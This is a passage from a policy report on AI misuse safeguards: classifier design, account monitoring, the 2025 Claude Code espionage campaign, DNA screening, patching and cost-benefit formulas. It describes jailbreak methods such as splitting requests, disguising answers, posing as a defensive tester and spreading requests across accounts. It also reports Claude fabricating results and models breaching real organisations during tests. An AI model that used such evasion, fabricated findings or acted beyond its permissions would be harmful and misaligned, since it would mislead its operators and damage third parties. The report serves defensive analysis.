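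Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began work on the second generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by looking for weaknesses in the first. Its two classifiers judged the question and the answer separately, and attackers exploited this by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts or by having the model disguise its answer. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with another. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

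Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. This worked better but took 50% more computing than the first generation. They then added a cheap first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which sends about 5.5% of traffic onwards. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe:

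final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

OpenAI's systems also have two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues say that OpenAI's first stage looks for a dangerous topic, such as biology, while their own looks for an attempted jailbreak.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
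| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

*A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.*

The most convincing result is the reduction in how much computing the safeguard needs. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing used by Claude Opus 4, which is little enough to run it on all traffic.

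The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop suggests, because that figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the version without the probe refused slightly less often than the version with it. The 0.05% is an average over all kinds of users, taken from a month-long shadow deployment in which the classifiers ran on real traffic as a trial. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, so a chemist probably gets more refusals than a novelist.

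The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weak. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage system's rate they would have found about 1.7, so the result doesn't show much of an improvement. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But expert testers outside the reward programme did find some for the two-stage system. They put in a lot of effort and used automated tools, and a state could do both.

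Companies that host open-weight models can use similar filters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is an input classifier with downloadable weights, and it too starts from written rules. Each rule describes a harm and the legitimate contexts the classifier should not flag, such as journalism, legal discussion or support for victims.

### What a whole account reveals

An attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. If a filter catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. But an attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds will be caught nine times on average before that. A provider that looks at the account's history, instead of treating every request separately, can see those failed attempts and has good reason to investigate.

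The same arithmetic that makes one alarm nearly worthless makes several alarms strong evidence. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that the filter flags 90% of an attacker's requests and 1% of everyone else's. The odds that an account is an attacker's start at 1 to 9,999, and each flagged request multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.01, which is 90. If an account sends a few requests and the filter flags all of them, the probability that it belongs to an attacker is:

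- 0.9% after one request
- 45% after two
- 98.6% after three.

Real alarms aren't independent, so estimates that assume they are will be too optimistic. A penetration tester doing contracted work may set off the same alarm all day, and the hundredth alarm is no more evidence of his intentions than the first. The number of requests also matters. If 1% of innocent requests set off an alarm, an innocent account that sends 1,000 requests will collect about ten false alarms by chance.

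The pattern across an account's requests is more useful evidence of misuse than any single request. Administrators routinely list the programs running on a server, check whether old passwords still work, and sort databases by how sensitive their contents are. A security tester might do all of this for one client. If an account does it to thirty unrelated organisations in several countries and keeps the data, few innocent explanations remain, even though each request on its own would look like ordinary work.

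Attackers can hide a pattern of misuse by spreading their requests over several accounts. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a weakness of classifiers, along with splitting a task into harmless-looking steps. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, and a provider can look for accounts that share a payment method or work on the same target.

Rate limits slow attacks that need many requests. But companies also use them for billing and to allocate capacity, so customers who pay more get higher limits. In documents from May 2026, Ansari found that Anthropic's lowest tier for developers allowed 50 requests a minute and its highest allowed 4,000. Neither limit would slow someone who needs only a few dozen answers about a biological weapon.

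### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

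**The model** mapped the targets' networks, found weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that it did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also made up some results, listing passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

The tools and connections were mostly ordinary. The group used free, open-source programs that penetration testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers. It connected them to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. The group built its own program to divide each attack into small tasks, give them to several copies of Claude and track progress.

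Human operators picked the targets and made the main decisions. They approved the move from looking for weak points to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Claude determined much of how an approved attack was carried out, because it found the way in and wrote the code for it.

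Claude's training to refuse harmful requests didn't prevent any of this. The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive tests, and each small task looked legitimate unless seen alongside the others. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could work. That speed shows that a program was sending the requests, but many honest companies also run automated scans. It becomes suspicious when combined with the number of targets and what happened to their data.

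Anthropic doesn't give a start date for the operation, so it is hard to judge how late the detection came. The operation had lasted at least several days, since Claude kept track of its work across sessions over that time, and some break-ins had already succeeded. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and informed the affected organisations and the authorities. A ban stops an attacker from using the model but doesn't remove him from a network he has already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its network access to other teams, and only the victims could cut off that access.

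### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Security specialists questioned the report soon after it came out. CyberScoop quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complaining that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the network addresses an attacker used, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. Without them, outsiders can hardly check the report's account. Beaumont also said that all the techniques were off-the-shelf. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* both report that experts questioned how autonomous the operation was.

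Anthropic agrees with Beaumont about the tools, but says the way the group coordinated them was new. The 80% to 90% figure deserves more suspicion. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, and doesn't explain how it weighed an hour of automatic scanning against a two-minute decision to attack. It could see only what passed through Claude, so it would have missed any work the operators did elsewhere. The company also has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells AI and its report ends by encouraging security teams to use AI for defence.

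These doubts don't change the main lesson about monitoring. Even if people did half the work, the individual requests still looked harmless, and the pattern across them revealed the group.

Anthropic has since reported many more cases. It examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. These cases show that account monitoring regularly finds serious attackers. They can't show what share it finds, because the data don't include attackers the company missed. Some of the credit also belongs to outside intelligence partners and public sources, which Anthropic's *Threat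 Intelligence* lists among the ways the company learns of misuse.

### What an agent is allowed to touch

The spies built their own software around Claude, so they decided which tools it could use. Tool permissions do little against an attacker who sets them. They are more useful when an honest company runs the agent and the danger is a dishonest employee, an outsider who tricks the agent, or the agent itself choosing a harmful method.

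A company can restrict an agent by telling it what not to do or by making the action impossible. The instruction "never delete customer records" works only if the model follows it. If the agent's database account can read records but not change them, the agent can't delete them even if the model ignores the instruction. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that programmers write into the instruction files of coding agents. By a strict count, only 4.4% of these rules had a matching built-in control. The rest depended on the model following them or on some barrier outside the agent.

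The Frontier Model Forum describes several safeguards that companies can place around a model. They can require human approval before an agent runs code, limit how long it may work unsupervised, and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks. Companies that build agents often have to set up these safeguards themselves. Of the four companies whose documents Ansari compared, only OpenAI offered a ready-made sandbox for general agent work, while the other three mostly gave customers guidance on building one.

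In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ended up running on 15 systems. Anthropic had meant the models to hack, but not to attack these organisations. They could reach real targets because the test environment wasn't closed off. Isolating it from outside networks would have prevented the harm, even if the models had behaved the same way.

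### Who can see what

Each company that handles a request sees a different part of what the user is doing. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms for governing models in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and considers which work against which adversary. The division of duties below draws on that taxonomy.

| Party | What it can observe | What it usually can't observe | What it can reasonably do |
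|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Requests, answers and patterns across customers | The builder's individual users, and what happens outside the model | Classifiers, account monitoring, rate limits, suspension |
| Application builder | Its own users, the agent's tool calls and their results | What the same people do in other applications | Identifying users, tool permissions, approvals, sandboxes |
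| Model-hosting site | Uploaded files, their descriptions and downloads | What people do with their copies | Removing models made for attacks |
| Cloud provider that rents out machines | The customer, the payment, and how much computing it uses and where | Requests and answers | Checking customers, keeping records, shutting down machines after a credible report |

This division of duties assumes that all four parties are honest. In the espionage campaign, the application builder was the attacker, so the builder's duties gave no protection, and the developer was the only company in the chain in a position to notice the misuse. A developer therefore shouldn't leave all the monitoring to builders, even though builders know their users better.

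Cloud providers have more responsibility when they run a model for their customers instead of only renting out machines. Requests then pass through their systems, and they can add their own safeguards. Google, for example, checks for suspected child sexual abuse material in images that customers send to Anthropic's models on its platform, separately from Anthropic's own filter. Amazon sells a filter that customers can configure. OpenAI offers its filter as a free separate service, which protects an application only if the builder uses it.

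A host is especially useful when someone has tampered with the model. Retraining can remove a model's refusals, but Ansari points out that it doesn't affect a separate classifier, a rate limit or the host's power to suspend an account. A person who strips the refusals out of an open-weight model and then runs it on a monitored service still faces all three.

Ansari found that companies already sell or use some version of 15 of the 20 mechanisms. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 as adequate against an individual user with few resources, 6 against a user with moderate resources, and 3 against one with the resources of a state. None was rated adequate against a state that runs the model itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, so the steep decline matters more than the exact counts.

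### Privacy and sealed computing

Account monitoring requires keeping records, which may contain medical questions, details of unreleased products or a lawyer's notes on a client. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of private communications, and finds it unclear whether privacy laws such as the European Union's allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Human review is the most intrusive part because a stranger reads what the customer wrote, and by the earlier arithmetic that customer is nearly always innocent.

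Providers limit the intrusion on customers' privacy by deleting logs. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. Deletion protects customers from leaks and curious employees, but it also limits what a search of the logs can find. If someone spreads a project over six months, a 30-day log holds no more than 30 days of it at a time, unless the provider kept earlier records because they looked suspicious.

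Confidential computing limits monitoring further. It runs a program in a sealed part of a computer's hardware, so even the machine's owner can't read the data inside. The hardware can also produce a certificate that shows which program is running. Google and Amazon sell these sealed environments, and Nvidia makes AI chips that support them. None of the four companies in Ansari's comparison offered the technique through its model API in May 2026. But a customer who rents suitable machines can run an open-weight model this way, and the cloud provider then can't inspect the requests even if the police ask it to.

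The technique can also support safeguards. A provider could put the classifier inside the sealed environment with the model, let only the alarms out, and use the certificate to prove to a regulator that the classifier was running. Ansari thinks that sealed environments could in principle reconcile verification with privacy, but no legal framework for requiring this exists yet. A sealed environment also wouldn't reduce false alarms. If only 0.9% of the classifier's alarms are correct, reviewers would have to find the one real misuse among more than a hundred flagged requests, either without reading them or by asking customers to unseal them.

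## Safeguards outside the AI system

A terrorist who runs a downloaded model on his own machines avoids every identity check, filter and account monitor. But to make a virus he still needs genetic material, which he may have to buy, and to shut down a hospital's computers he still needs a way into them. Downstream safeguards apply at these later steps, so they work equally well whichever model he used, if any.

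Suppose ten people are planning an attack (the numbers are invented). Four use one company's hosted model, three use a downloaded model and three use no AI. A perfect filter on the hosted model stops four, or fewer if some switch to another model. A check at a later step that all ten have to pass stops seven on average if it catches 70% of dangerous attempts.

People who guard later steps in an attack also tend to see more of what the attacker is doing. A DNA manufacturer reads the order, and a hospital can notice that someone is copying its files. In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, an email provider can inspect the link, which the model never receives. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) therefore urges more work on adapting society to AI, to complement changes to what AI systems can do.

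### When a later defence works

A step in an attack is worth defending only if attackers can't easily go around it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controls on nuclear weapons have been at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Cyberattacks rarely have such a bottleneck, because an attacker blocked from one way into a network can look for another.

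Defenders also have to recognise the danger when it reaches them. The border is hard for smugglers to avoid, but it gives little protection if agents can't identify what they find. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material, but they have no standard protocols for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Genetic material made in a laboratory can look like any routine sample.

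The defence also has to be ready before attackers get the new capability. This is the hardest condition to meet in cybersecurity, where defenders have to repair thousands of separate systems.

### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory that wants a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a manufacturer as text. Manufacturers that screen orders check both the customer and the sequence before filling, delaying or rejecting the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these manufacturers one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to use it.

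For years, screening in the United States was voluntary. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page of the government's health-preparedness office, sets out guidance that recommends it. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy with penalties. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, a certified supplier must:

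- screen every order above a minimum length, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must reject any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

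The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and even then private laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from any supplier. A supplier that serves only private customers can skip the checks and avoid their cost. NTI, a non-profit that campaigns on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier.

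*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays further doubts from American specialists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange the many already in use, but they don't have to. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it.

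An American policy also has limited reach abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules. Suppliers with no American customers have little incentive to do so.

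### How much coverage is enough

The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio has proposed targets for 2030. These include having more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines carry out screening, and having 90% of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and that 90% of those recognise a particular dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of being refused and a 28% chance of getting the order. If he can try three suppliers, the chance that at least one fills the order rises to 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%. Refusing orders is therefore not enough, but if suppliers also report the orders they refuse, the police can start looking for 72% of such attackers after their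 first attempt, before they have received anything.

This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know which suppliers are lax. An attacker who did would go straight to one of them, and 80% coverage would hardly help. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to make it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

### AI-designed proteins and the screening software

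Screening software has traditionally looked for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI can now redesign a protein to have a different sequence that may still do the same job. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested whether screening software would detect such redesigned sequences, and Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that some could evade it.

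The tests took place entirely on computers and didn't show that any of the designs would be dangerous. A redesigned protein may not work, so a sequence that screening misses isn't necessarily a threat. Still, the gap in screening was real, and screening companies wrote and shipped fixes before the paper appeared. That speed is a good argument for downstream defence. A better screening program also works against designs from every model, including models that people have already downloaded and developers can't recall.

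But the repair protects only the suppliers that install it, and new design methods will require more repairs. The Hindustan Times article argues that somebody has to fund regular updates and check that suppliers use them. Under the new American policy, NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening programs, but only as far as its funding allows. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported in early October 2026 that within days suppliers would have to catch sequences by what they do rather than what they resemble, and that the government hadn't issued the guidance it had promised.

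### Why patches arrive late

In cybersecurity, the later step is the break-in, which often depends on a flaw in the target's software. Once the target, such as a hospital, has installed a patch that repairs the flaw, an attacker can't use that flaw, however good his AI model is.

A report of a software flaw protects nobody until someone has worked out whether attackers can exploit the flaw, identified the systems at risk, developed a fix and put it into use, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced its security partners in August 2026. The program's maintainers, who may be a few volunteers, write the patch. Every organisation that runs the program then has to install it, and a hospital may first need to test the patch or wait until it can switch a machine off. Publishing a patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which makes the delay more dangerous for anyone who hasn't installed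 it.

Researchers who find a software flaw usually give the maintainers time to fix it before making it public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will shorten this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it reports from January 2027. The company says different AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping one secret for months protects people less than it used to.

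That reasoning is sound, but setting a deadline doesn't provide people to do the work. Anthropic already has serious reports that have passed the old 90-day limit. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet protocol specifications, because fixing a specification means changing a document that many programs follow.

### What the programmes of 2026 have fixed

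The AI companies' defensive programmes have found far more flaws than anyone has repaired. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing. The project's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that only 33 organisations had supplied data and that over 9,300 patches had come out. There were therefore about seven patches for every hundred flaws, although one patch can repair several.

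A separate count by the security company VulnCheck looks much worse. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses Anthropic's public ledger of its findings. On 2 November the ledger had 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. It had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes in the previous two months.

The ledger probably undercounts the repairs. Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches, and VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. Some of the findings may also turn out not to be flaws. But even ten times as many repairs as the ledger shows would be less than 6% of the findings.

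Maintainers also have to spend time on reports that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner sends findings to open-source projects without human review. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess. By contrast, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed from a European review that combined several AI models with human experts, according to OpenAI. The projects and methods differed, so the gap doesn't measure the value of human review exactly, but maintainers have to check the findings themselves if no one does so beforehand.

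OpenAI's largest reported effort used GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Fernholz describes 948 *potential* issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, makes the stronger claim that the model developed working exploits for 948 flaws and that all were patched. The difference matters because a prepared patch doesn't protect users until the maintainers accept it and users install it.

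A smaller case is more convincing because CERT Polska, Poland's cyber-response team, checked the result. The team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that they prevented attacks it had already observed. Router owners still have to install the fixes.

The number of repairs is a poor measure of the harm prevented. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced. Early repair may have prevented attacks using the others, or attackers may never have wanted to use them. A programme that fixed a hundred flaws in water systems could prevent more harm than one that fixed ten thousand in software nobody attacks.

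### Adaptation buffers and the defender's window

All of this work has to finish before attackers can easily do the same things with AI. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the available time an **adaptation buffer**, the gap between a dangerous capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to models that almost anyone can use.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues against trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls quickly after the first model reaches it. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. Governments would have to watch more and more people, and their efforts would become less effective. She would rather use the time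 before a capability spreads to build defences.

Her idea amounts to a simple test. A defence is ready in time if

date the capability spreads − date work on the defence starts ≥ time the defence takes

Defenders can gain time in two ways. Developers can delay the spread of AI capabilities, for example by holding back open-weight releases for a while, and better forecasts let defenders start sooner. The defences don't have to involve AI. Toner suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, preparing to make vaccines quickly and helping infrastructure operators rework their security.

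OpenAI adopted a narrower version of the idea in 2026. In August, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best models in hacking ability, and he advised every organisation to start using AI on its own systems immediately. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defined the defender's window as "a limited opportunity" to give defenders advanced AI and strengthen protections before offensive abilities spread. Toner's buffer applies to any dangerous capability and any defence, while OpenAI's window is about cybersecurity and centres on a product that OpenAI sells. The company may be right about the urgency, but its commercial interest is a reason to ask whether more AI is what a given defender needs.

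### Whether anyone is using the time

In biology, the record so far is poor. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help beginners make known pathogens. The White House issued its screening policy 15 months after its own deadline. The policy won't take full effect until about two and a half years after Toner's warning, and even then it will cover only some buyers.

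Cyber defenders have moved faster, but they have much less time. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, a serious flaw that goes unrepaired for more than 90 days takes up much of the time before they catch up. Repairs can be quick in the best case. An AI agent found 13 issues on Brockman's own website in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour or so. But the site was simple, he owned it, and no essential service, such as a water supply, depended on it.

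Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that critical infrastructure operators have long lacked the money, staff and time for security. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion of support for water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and others with small budgets, which the company wants them to use within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* explains that the support is credit for OpenAI's own products. A utility can use it to find flaws and draft fixes, and the programme includes training, but the credit can't pay for an engineer or a new pump controller. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that OpenAI announced the support on the day it released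 GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated Critical for cyber capability.

Other work and expenses fall on people who don't profit from AI. Software maintainers assess vulnerability reports, and careful DNA suppliers pay for screening while their rivals skip it. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter, asks governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. This is reasonable because a free security scan does little for a town that can't afford to fix the problems it finds.

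Some systems can't be patched without interrupting an essential service. For these, the letter recommends compensating controls, which are other protections that make the flaw harder to reach. A water company might disconnect an old controller from the internet or let only one computer send it commands. OpenAI says that water utilities it helped after recent attacks developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the water kept running, so operators shouldn't assume that an old system can't be fixed. The company doesn't say how many systems were patched this way.

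### Attacks with no adequate later defence

A more basic limit of downstream defence is that some attacks may never pass through a step that anyone can guard well. Gronvall points out in the report by 王 that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. An attacker who used one of them would not place a synthesis order for anyone to screen, and the remaining defences would start only after people fell ill. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. These measures can save a great many lives, but only by reducing the damage after an attack has happened.

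ChinaTalk makes a related objection, that a system that works 99.9% of the time can still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap. The risk depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% for ten attempts and about 63% for a thousand. A skilled attacker who deliberately looks for the gap has better odds. Later defences are therefore most reliable against a small number of amateurs, and AI could increase both the number and the skill of attackers.

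Recovering from a cyberattack isn't always an adequate substitute for preventing it. Backups can restore a hospital's records, but they can't help a patient who needed surgery while the computers were down. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short or the repairs too hard, and that AI-aided attacks could then do huge damage. Where no later defence is good enough, defenders have to rely more on safeguards on the model and on access, even if these can only delay the attacker.

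## How to choose where a safeguard goes

Anyone choosing where to put a safeguard has to estimate how much misuse it would stop in each place and how much legitimate use it would prevent. A safeguard that catches most attackers can still be a mistake if it turns away too many honest users. Preventing enough harm can justify a safeguard even if it ruins the product for everybody. Anyone making the choice also has to check whether one event could defeat several safeguards at once.

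### The Misuse Chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides misuse into three stages, called the Misuse Chain. First someone gets the capabilities they need, then their use of those capabilities causes harm, and then other people respond.

| Stage | What a safeguard can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Keep the attacker from getting what he needs | Filtering training data, checking identities, blocking answers, restricting chemicals |
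| Harm | Stop an attack from reaching people, or limit the damage | Email filters, software patches, removing fake images |
| Response | Punish the attacker, compensate victims, change the rules | Prosecution, refunds, new security checks |

The capabilities stage also covers safeguards outside AI, because a design for a poison harms nobody until someone makes the poison. Screening DNA orders therefore belongs to this stage, alongside filters and identity checks, even though it is a downstream safeguard. The chain sorts safeguards by how far the attacker has got rather than by what someone would have to change to remove them. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a revised version of the paper, keeps the chain and mentions DNA screening as an example of a restriction outside AI.

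Responses to misuse can also prevent later misuse. In 2019, a Harvard student submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until he told them what he had done. Partly because of this, the US government added checks against automated comments to its own consultation website. American law lets credit-card holders challenge fraudulent charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security even though they didn't commit the fraud.

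In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell prefer safeguards at the later stages where possible, because these usually do less damage to legitimate use. Restricting capabilities is less targeted, because whoever does it has seen less of what the attacker is doing. They think it is most justified when the harm is large, when later safeguards don't work well enough alone, or when the restriction hardly affects honest users. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. They are very hard to defend against, so governments try to limit who can get them.

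### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Nearly every safeguard against misuse also gets in the way of some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose judging it by multiplying two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

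Anderljung and Hazell define targetedness inconsistently. The numerator is the loss of legitimate use in the sentence that introduces the ratio, but misuse in the formula. They almost certainly meant the formula, because they later call a high ratio desirable.

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of use. Targetedness is the share of that harm a safeguard prevents divided by the share of that value it destroys. Their product is the harm prevented divided by the value destroyed, so a safeguard is better than no safeguard if the product is above 1.

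For an invented example, let all the legitimate use of a hosted model be worth 1, and measure harm in the same units. The developer could add a filter that stops 90% of misuse and 1% of use, add an identity gate that stops 60% and 5%, or withdraw the model, which stops all of both. The net gain from each is

net gain = share of misuse stopped × harm − share of use lost

| Safeguard | Targetedness | Net gain if harm is 0.05 | Net gain if harm is 50 |
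|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 90 | +0.035 | +44.99 |
| Identity gate | 12 | −0.02 | +29.95 |
| Withdrawal | 1 | −0.95 | +49 |

If the harm is 0.05, as it might be for a model misused only for petty fraud, the filter is the only safeguard worth having. If the harm is 50, withdrawal is best despite having by far the worst ratio, because the filter would let through a tenth of the harm, or 5, which is five times the value of the legitimate use it preserves.

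Withdrawal stops the 10% of misuse that the filter misses, but it also gives up the 99% of use that the filter preserves. It is therefore better than the filter only if 0.1 × harm is more than 0.99, which means the harm must be more than 9.9.

The product of the two ratios therefore shows whether a safeguard is better than nothing, but not which safeguard is best. At a harm of 50, the product is 4,500 for the filter and 50 for withdrawal, yet withdrawal does more good. A developer that picked the safeguard with the higher product would always choose the filter, however harmful the misuse.

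These results change when people can switch to another model. Suppose the harm is 50, but nine-tenths of the attackers could switch to another company's model, while honest users have no good alternative because their software depends on this one. Only a tenth of the harm then depends on what the developer does. Withdrawal prevents 5 in harm and loses 1 in benefit to honest users, for a net gain of 4, while the filter has a net gain of 4.49. The developer should count only the harm the model adds, called its uplift, and only the benefit that honest users couldn't get elsewhere.

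Some drawbacks and benefits of safeguards are also easy to leave out. Keeping academics away from a frontier model means fewer people can find its faults. But a safeguard can make a product more valuable to honest users. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it. Few people would then find email useful, so spam filters probably enable more legitimate use than they block.

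The harm is the hardest number to estimate. For a catastrophe, it is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss, and two sensible people could disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. We can use the formula to check whether their disagreement changes the choice of safeguard, though not to resolve it. For example, someone who thinks the harm is 0.1 and someone who thinks it is 8 should both choose the filter over the gate or withdrawal.

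### The same choice for open weights

If the developer releases the model's weights, an attacker can delete the filter and get around the identity gate by downloading a copy from someone who passed it. In the worst case, neither safeguard stops any misuse. The net gain is then −0.01 for the filter and −0.05 for the identity gate, however large the harm is (or zero for both, if honest users get around them too). Withholding the weights still gains −0.95 or +49, as withdrawal did, but the developer has to do it before release.

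Withholding the model becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds 9.9 if there is a working filter, but once it exceeds 1 if there isn't. A model whose harm falls between those levels can therefore be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish.

This comparison is a little unfair to open weights, which let people adapt a model and keep their data on their own machines. Let published weights be worth 1.25 to honest users, while the hosted model is still worth 1. Publishing then yields 1.25 minus the harm, and hosting with the filter yields 0.99 minus a tenth of the harm. The best choice is to

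- publish the weights if the harm is below about 0.29;
- host the model with a filter if it is between 0.29 and 9.9;
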